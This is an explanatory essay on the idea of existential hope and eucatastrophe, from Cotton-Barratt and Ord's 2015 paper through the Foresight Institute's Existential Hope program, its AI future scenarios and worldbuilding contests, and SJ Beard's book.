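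The authors' examples tend to support her. The LessWrong announcement of the paper gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an organization that reduces risk, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as one that increases hope. In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) suggests aiming for long-term governance, but adds that its benefit may come from lower existential risk once we have it.

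Greaves uses a simple model to show how the two aims are related. In the model, a good outcome may or may not happen. The future is worth far more with it than without it, but even without it the future is worth far more than extinction. The table gives these three cases values of 100, 10 and 0. It shows how expected value changes once it is settled whether the outcome will happen, both in absolute terms and as a percentage of the earlier expected value.

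| Probability of the good outcome | Expected value beforehand | Change if it happens | Change if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | +85.5 (590%) | −4.5 (31%) |
| 50% | 55 | +45 (82%) | −45 (82%) |
| 95% | 95.5 | +4.5 (5%) | −85.5 (90%) |

If the good outcome has a 50% chance, it is an existential eucatastrophe by Greaves's definition. Its absence is an existential catastrophe if we set the threshold at half of expected value, which she considers reasonable. Making the good outcome more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. At 5%, the bad outcome is close to what everyone expected, so making the good one more likely only increases hope. At 95%, the good outcome is close to the status quo, so making it more likely only reduces risk.

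In all three rows, raising the probability of the good outcome by one percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value, so the work is worth the same whether people call it reducing risk or increasing hope. An altruist who only wants to maximize expected value could do without the term "existential hope".

Greaves gives another reason why missing a eucatastrophe need not be a catastrophe. We naturally think of founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, but we don't think of never founding one that way. The founding could therefore be a eucatastrophe even though never founding one is not a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made a similar point about a planet where life might have arisen but didn't. They find it clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

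The model also has only two outcomes, while real futures may vary continuously in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make future civilization 5% less valuable at all times. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Forming the government would therefore be a mistake, even though it would reduce existential risk. But the 4 points gained by refusing it are far too few to count as a eucatastrophe. Many worthwhile improvements to the long-term future could be about this size, and neither of the 2015 terms covers them.

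The best case for talking about hope may be psychological. Someone in the LessWrong discussion argued that focusing on risks draws attention to strategies that tackle them directly, when it might be better to aim for a good intermediate state of the world. This is plausible, though no one in the thread gave evidence for it. Greaves leaves open whether there are any likely eucatastrophes that we could do much to bring about.

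### When the average misleads or doesn't exist

Expected value can depend almost entirely on one unlikely outcome. Suppose the future has a 1% chance of being worth 10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth 10. Its expected value is 109.9. An event that removes the small chance and leaves a certain 10 destroys 91% of this, so it counts as an existential catastrophe, even though in 99 cases out of 100 the future would have been worth 10 anyway. A LessWrong reader doubted that such an event should be called an existential catastrophe. Another replied that Bostrom had exactly this situation in mind, because a small chance of colonizing the galaxy may account for much of the future's expected value. That reply is sufficient for someone who accepts expected value as a guide to action.

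Anders Sandberg, a colleague of the two authors, raised a more technical problem in a 2015 blog post. If there is no limit to how valuable the future could be, its expected value may be infinite or undefined. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the future is worth 2, a quarter chance that it is worth 4, an eighth chance that it is worth 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If an asteroid then gave humanity a 99% chance of extinction, the expected value would still be infinite, because 1% of an infinite total is infinite. Under the definition, no value would have been lost.

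Sandberg's example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. If a disaster cut off the upper half of the curve, things would plainly be worse, but comparing averages could not show it.

He suggests comparing the whole distributions by stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability for some levels. On the standard Cauchy curve, the chance of a value above 1 is 25%, and the chance of a value above −1 is 75%. After the disaster, those chances are 0% and 50%. The old prospect gives a higher chance of exceeding every level, so we can say the event was bad without calculating an average.

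This repairs only part of the definition. Dominance can show that one prospect is better than another, but not by how much, and an existential catastrophe has to be a *large* loss. It also gives no ranking when an event makes both extinction and a splendid future more likely, since neither prospect then dominates the other. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, is more optimistic. He argues that, with enough background uncertainty, dominance can reproduce most of the plausible conclusions of expected-value reasoning and avoid most of its paradoxes. Greaves allows people who prefer another decision theory to replace expected value with that theory's measure.

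### Why they chose "hope"

On 10 January 2015, Cotton-Barratt announced the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The next day, a reader objected that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair rather than of existential risk. The reader said that "existential" already made some people think of existentialism, and that "hope" would make the confusion worse.

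Cotton-Barratt replied that he had not noticed this, but did not think it was reason enough to drop the term. He explained that English has no word like "risk" for the chance of something good. Earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", until someone pointed out that "eucatastrophe" is very obscure and that most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad.

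Other readers offered alternatives. "Existential reward" was not well received. Cotton-Barratt liked the associations of "existential dream", but it did not sound like something that one could increase or decrease. Even the person who thought of "existential profit" and "existential gain" found them too commercial. Years later, the Foresight Institute also offered alternatives when it looked for a better word.

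Some readers were already using the idea more loosely than the paper, whose definition of a eucatastrophe excludes good things that everyone expects. One listed worldwide veganism, drought-resistant crops and an end to secret bank accounts. Another proposed the full automation of labor and whole brain emulation, which means copying a human mind into a computer. Someone replied that humanity would probably develop these technologies anyway, so it was unclear how much they would add to long-term expected value.

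"Hope" usually means a state of mind, but the paper uses it to mean a probability, which can be high even if everyone is miserable. Sandberg later used the word in its ordinary sense. In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, which he wrote at the end of 2018 after a weekend with the Foresight Institute, he calls hope a mental state and says it is a virtue in Christian theology because it is the antidote to despair.

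## The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program

When Sandberg spent his weekend with the Foresight Institute in 2018, Allison Duettmann, now its president, had already started the website ExistentialHope.com, which she named after Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper. That August, Moore (2018) described the site as having 24 pages of reading and listening material, with suggestions for action and room for public comments. Its subjects included nuclear war, the great filter, life extension and moral philosophy. One page, "Existential Angst & Existential Hope", included works by Nietzsche and Sartre, so Duettmann seems to have welcomed the association with existentialism that had worried a reader of the 2015 announcement.

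In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope*, a member of the team redesigning the site called it "long dormant". The team wanted to sort the material and turn the site into a hub for people and organizations working towards good futures.

By December 2026 the program had a podcast and supported seven early-career scientists or entrepreneurs a year as fellows. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* lists recent podcast episodes on choosing politicians by lottery, letting an AI run a laboratory, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that the safest AI may be one that is unsure what we want. Much of the program's money comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026), a grant notice from July, recommends $485,000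 to expand the program and bring in more people from around the world.

### A revived dog and a better word

The Foresight Institute began the relaunch with a monthly "Hope Drop" built around one imagined event. First, a podcast guest named something that would inspire existential hope. Christine Peterson, who co-founded the institute, chose a dog returning to active life after cryopreservation (storage at a very low temperature after death). An artist who goes by TTY then made a picture of the event, which the institute sold as an NFT, a digital certificate of ownership. Members of the public could also compete for 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, by writing about a day in a world where the event had happened. The institute asked them to describe how people would feel and react, and what hope they might take from it.

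Peterson's example works because everyone can picture a dog. It also fits a distinction that Sandberg takes from the philosopher Jayne Waterworth in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. We can hope for something because we have some idea how it might come about, as with fixing climate change, or hope for something that is merely possible. Sandberg's example of the second kind is resurrecting the dead, which we don't know how to begin doing, but a revived dog would give us a starting point.

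The dog's revival would be a poor example of an existential eucatastrophe as the 2015 paper defines one, because one more living dog would add almost nothing to the value of the future. The revival would mostly be evidence that the technique works, and by Greaves's reasoning about good and bad discoveries, the eucatastrophe would be whatever made the technique work. Peterson claimed only that the revival was a possible turning point for longevity and was not as unlikely as many people think.

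The same newsletter offered another 0.15 ether for a better word than "eucatastrophe". It quoted Tolkien's 1944 letter in the word's favor, but the organizers had found that many listeners heard only an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe". The same problem had led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to "existential hope". Entrants could draw on Greek, Latin or any other language, as long as the new word made people think of a big positive surprise.

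No winner seems to have caught on. The Foresight Institute's newsletter introduction, *What if the future could actually be good?*, uses no word for the event. It defines existential hope as the belief that we can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives, and adds that great outcomes "aren't guaranteed". The 2015 paper had used "existential hope" for a probability.

### Six futures from 2023

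Beatrice Erkers runs the program. On 27 February 2023 the institute held a workshop in San Francisco, with Toby Ord and Robin Hanson among the speakers. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) summarizes six of the scenarios that participants wrote.

In "Epistemic Revolution", AI helps people learn much faster and settle their conflicts, while strong safeguards protect their privacy. In "AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing", career coaches, sleep trackers and financial apps analyze a person's past choices and point out where they conflict with the person's values. "Good Singularity" has a universal basic income, a "true truth system" that makes institutions accountable, and technology that advances at the best possible rate. In "Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia", artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) and clean energy have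 made material goods abundant, and AI mediates between communities of people who find meaning in the same things.

The other two are more playful. "Multigenerational Habitat in Space" has ships with fish ponds, zero-gravity sports and a world's fair in orbit, and doesn't mention AI. In "Flying Cows", people cross the countryside on flying electric bicycles alongside drone birds and animals.

These are mostly lists of good things, with little explanation of how to achieve them. Only "Good Singularity" has a timetable. After ten years there are fewer wars, Congress has higher approval ratings, and there are "windfall trusts", presumably funds that share the profits of AI; after fifty years the whole vision has come true. "Epistemic Revolution" and "Flying Cows" name some obstacles, including climate change and the concentration of AI in a few hands, but neither explains how people overcame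 them.

"Paretotopia" also borrows an economic term that is too weak to describe the intended world, one in which everyone benefits. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A world in which one man owns everything may qualify, since giving anything to the others would leave him with less. Making everyone better off is a separate and much harder condition to meet.

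One day was too short for the workshop to produce a plan, and the organizers said they aimed only to get clearer about what positive futures might look like. The program asks more of participants in its later work on AI.

### A hackathon and a course

The next event was a hackathon on "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale, which the Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Francisco on 5 and 6 February 2024. FLI's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes the task as taking near-term scenarios and working out which institutions, existing or new, could help people develop such AI safely. This is a better question than what the good future looks like, because somebody could start building an institution the following week.

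The program also turned to worldbuilding, which novelists and game designers use to work out an imagined world in detail. Entrants in an early contest had to create worlds set in 2045. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes the second-place entry, "Rising Choir", as a world in which AI and robots are part of everyday life and a system called V.O.I.C.E. changes how people take part in democracy.

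A free online course followed in 2025. It takes about an hour and a half and ends with students designing a hopeful world for 2035. FLI's description mentions backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the launch announcement, posted in *elteerkers's Quick takes*, elte concedes that the course probably contains few new ideas for readers who already worry about AI. The course is meant to bring in newcomers, especially those without a technical background, and get them thinking about governance and alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

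In 2026 the program added a $10,000 contest for graduates of the course, with $5,000 for the best world and five smaller prizes. The judging criteria in Foresight Institute's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* address most of the weaknesses of the 2023 scenarios. A world had to be ambitious but close enough to the present to trace a path to it. Its technology, society, daily life and conflicts had to fit together, and it should be "meaningfully good without feeling naive". Entrants could use AI tools, which seems fair given the subject but makes the entries weaker evidence of what people hope for.

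### AI Pathways

The program's most detailed work on AI is a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Erkers, published in August 2025 as Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had already used the name for a separate project with FLI. Metaculus said that participants in that project discussed four scenarios for 2030 to help American policymakers.

Petrini and Erkers interviewed researchers, engineers and officials, and revised their drafts after several rounds of comments. Cotton-Barratt was a contributor. The scenarios run to 2035. In a LessWrong post, the Foresight Institute called them starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". Both scenarios are alternatives to the race toward AGI, which the Future of Life Institute's interview *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) calls the default.

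In the Tool AI scenario, developers build powerful systems that people can control, often for a narrow purpose, and avoid giving them much general intelligence or freedom to act on their own. The idea is that such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI with less danger. One of the scenario's responses to lost wages is a set of national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens, though poverty remains a problem.

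The other scenario takes its name from d/acc, short for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration. Supporters of d/acc, among them Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, want to speed up technology selectively, favoring tools that protect people and don't concentrate power. The Foresight Institute wanted to make this idea concrete, and the scenario is most tangible on electricity and food. In the scenario, communities own solar panels and batteries that earn money by trading power and can disconnect from the main grid when it fails. Container farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists spread their careers across universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, so they depend less on any one institution.

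The energy system is possible because falling costs and new sources of income let local power pay for itself, and because successful projects sell services to the grid instead of trying to leave it. One serious, acknowledged tension is "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power and poor ones are left with a fragile grid.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought several of these details were too optimistic. The reader objected that batteries were far too expensive to store days' worth of electricity, that farms under artificial light were inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialize. The best argument for writing scenarios in this much detail is that readers can criticize them in this way, which nobody could have done with "Flying Cows".

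The same reader raised a larger problem with Tool AI. Nearly all the experts interviewed for the project preferred that future, at least for the near term, but only one of 39 Forum users the reader had surveyed about AI policy voted to ban AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Erkers replied that a permanent ban was a different question. Her interviewees mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that preserves "option value", because society could still develop AGI later, after it had absorbed the tools and prepared itself.

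This makes the proposal more attractive but doesn't explain who would hold back. A company that lets its tool act autonomously can sell a more useful product than a rival that doesn't, so the scenario depends on laws, liability rules or customers that make restraint profitable.

By late 2026 the assumption of restraint looks much weaker than it did when the scenarios came out. The strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are general-purpose and work as agents, alone or in large teams, often on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Narrow tools might have managed some of this too, but the benefits have come from general systems. The world of tools that Erkers's experts wanted to preserve as an option is now harder to choose, because companies and customers would have to give up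 something they already use.

The d/acc scenario has held up somewhat better. A few companies own the leading models, but the best ones that anyone can download are only some months behind, so decentralization is still technically possible. It also gives attackers the same models, and the scenario works only if defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

The institute and Metaculus turned important milestones from both scenarios into forecasting questions, and the eight people who wrote the best comments on them shared $5,000. The contest ended in November 2025, but the questions accept forecasts until 2030. I think this is the most useful part of the project, because the scenarios aren't offered as predictions and would otherwise be very hard to prove wrong. However, the prize rewarded good arguments because it was too early to judge accuracy, and forecasting will stop five years before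 the scenarios end.

A newer part of the program catalogs things that don't exist yet but already affect what people fund and build. In *Hyper-Entities*, Petrini and Erkers chose 39 of these from more than 300 candidates found in the institute's podcasts, essays and contest entries.

### Do hopeful pictures change decisions?

The program's rationale, as its organizers wrote when they announced the hackathon, is that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine". Taken literally, this is false. Nobody imagined the origin of life beforehand, and the people who started the industrial revolution, which Greaves lists as a possible past eucatastrophe, had no idea what it would lead to. A more careful version is that people are more likely to reach a good future *on purpose* if they can describe it. That is plausible, but it needs evidence.

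As evidence, FLI cites the optimistic science fiction of the 1960s, above all *Star Trek*, which it credits with inspiring real inventions and changing attitudes to technology. The fiction may have had these effects, but they are hard to separate from those of the space race, which the same engineers grew up with. A proper test would give some people a hopeful scenario, give others a gloomy one or none, and compare what they later chose to study, fund or vote for. Neither organization cites such a test in making its case.

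The nearest evidence comes from psychology. Sandberg distinguishes hope from optimism, the general view that good things are likely to happen. Someone can see overwhelming problems and still hope that something will get us through. Sandberg cites the psychologist C.R. Snyder, who treats hope as a trait that combines a sense that one can achieve one's goals with an ability to think of ways to do so. The trait predicts students' academic achievement even after researchers allow for intelligence, personality and earlier results. Among law students, hope predicted achievement but optimism didn't, though both were associated with greater satisfaction with life.

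These findings favor the course over the 2023 scenarios, since backcasting gives people practice in finding ways to a goal, while the scenarios only list pleasant features. But the findings are correlations involving a lasting trait, so they don't show that an afternoon of worldbuilding makes anyone more hopeful. A student also has a lot of control over her grades, while one person has very little control over whether AI companies build agents.

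Fear also motivates people, including the founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, who started it because they were afraid that humanity might not survive the century. Hope and fear about AI may be closer than the program suggests, since both often start from anxiety about the present. A future in which Congress is popular and corporations no longer control AI fairly obviously reflects dissatisfaction with the 2020s. Some of the hopes are also much older than computers. Many religions expect release from death, toil and conflict at the end of history, and in several of the 2023 scenarios AI provides that release. This resemblance is a reason to check whether a scenario persuades us because it is well reasoned or because its story is familiar, though it doesn't make the hopes wrong.

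Vividness also carries a risk, because each detail added to a story makes it easier to picture but cannot make it more likely to come true.

Governments use scenarios for a more modest purpose, which does not depend on the futures being attractive. Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* to help departments test their policies against different outcomes. It hopes officials across government will plan from the same baseline, which would give the scenarios a clear way to influence decisions. The Foresight Institute likewise suggests that policymakers ask how their proposals would fare in each of its two worlds, but it has no authority over government departments.

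### Beard's existential hope

SJ Beard, a philosopher at the Cambridge center, uses the phrase in another sense in the 2025 book *Existential Hope*. According to Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, Beard's hope grows out of the courage to face our problems, the curiosity to understand them, and the compassion to work on them with others, and is not the same as cheerfulness or optimism. Beard criticizes heroic action and striving for utopia, and argues that the forces threatening humanity as a whole are already harming its most vulnerable members.

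In a talk summarized by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Beard described existential hope as the possibility that we are the first species on Earth able to foresee its own annihilation and shape its future to avoid it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call avoiding annihilation a reduction in existential risk. Beard sees hope and risk as two ways of looking at the same problems, and prefers hope because it draws attention to what needs to change and what each of us can do about it.

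In February 2026, Beard argued on the program's own podcast, Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*, that aiming for a "happy ever after" may be dangerous and that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire, according to the episode summary. This argument challenges the program, which gives prizes for imaginary worlds. Beard also wanted a broad mix of people, not only experts at the top, to take part in decisions about AI.

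The objection applies strongly to "Good Singularity", because after fifty years that world has nothing left to fix. It applies less to *AI Pathways*, which admits that poverty and unequal protection remain, and to the course, whose judges ask for worlds that are not perfect. But improving things one generation at a time assumes that each generation can correct the last one's mistakes. If powerful AI could make a bad arrangement permanent, as in Greaves's secret lock-in, people would need some idea beforehand of which arrangements to avoid.
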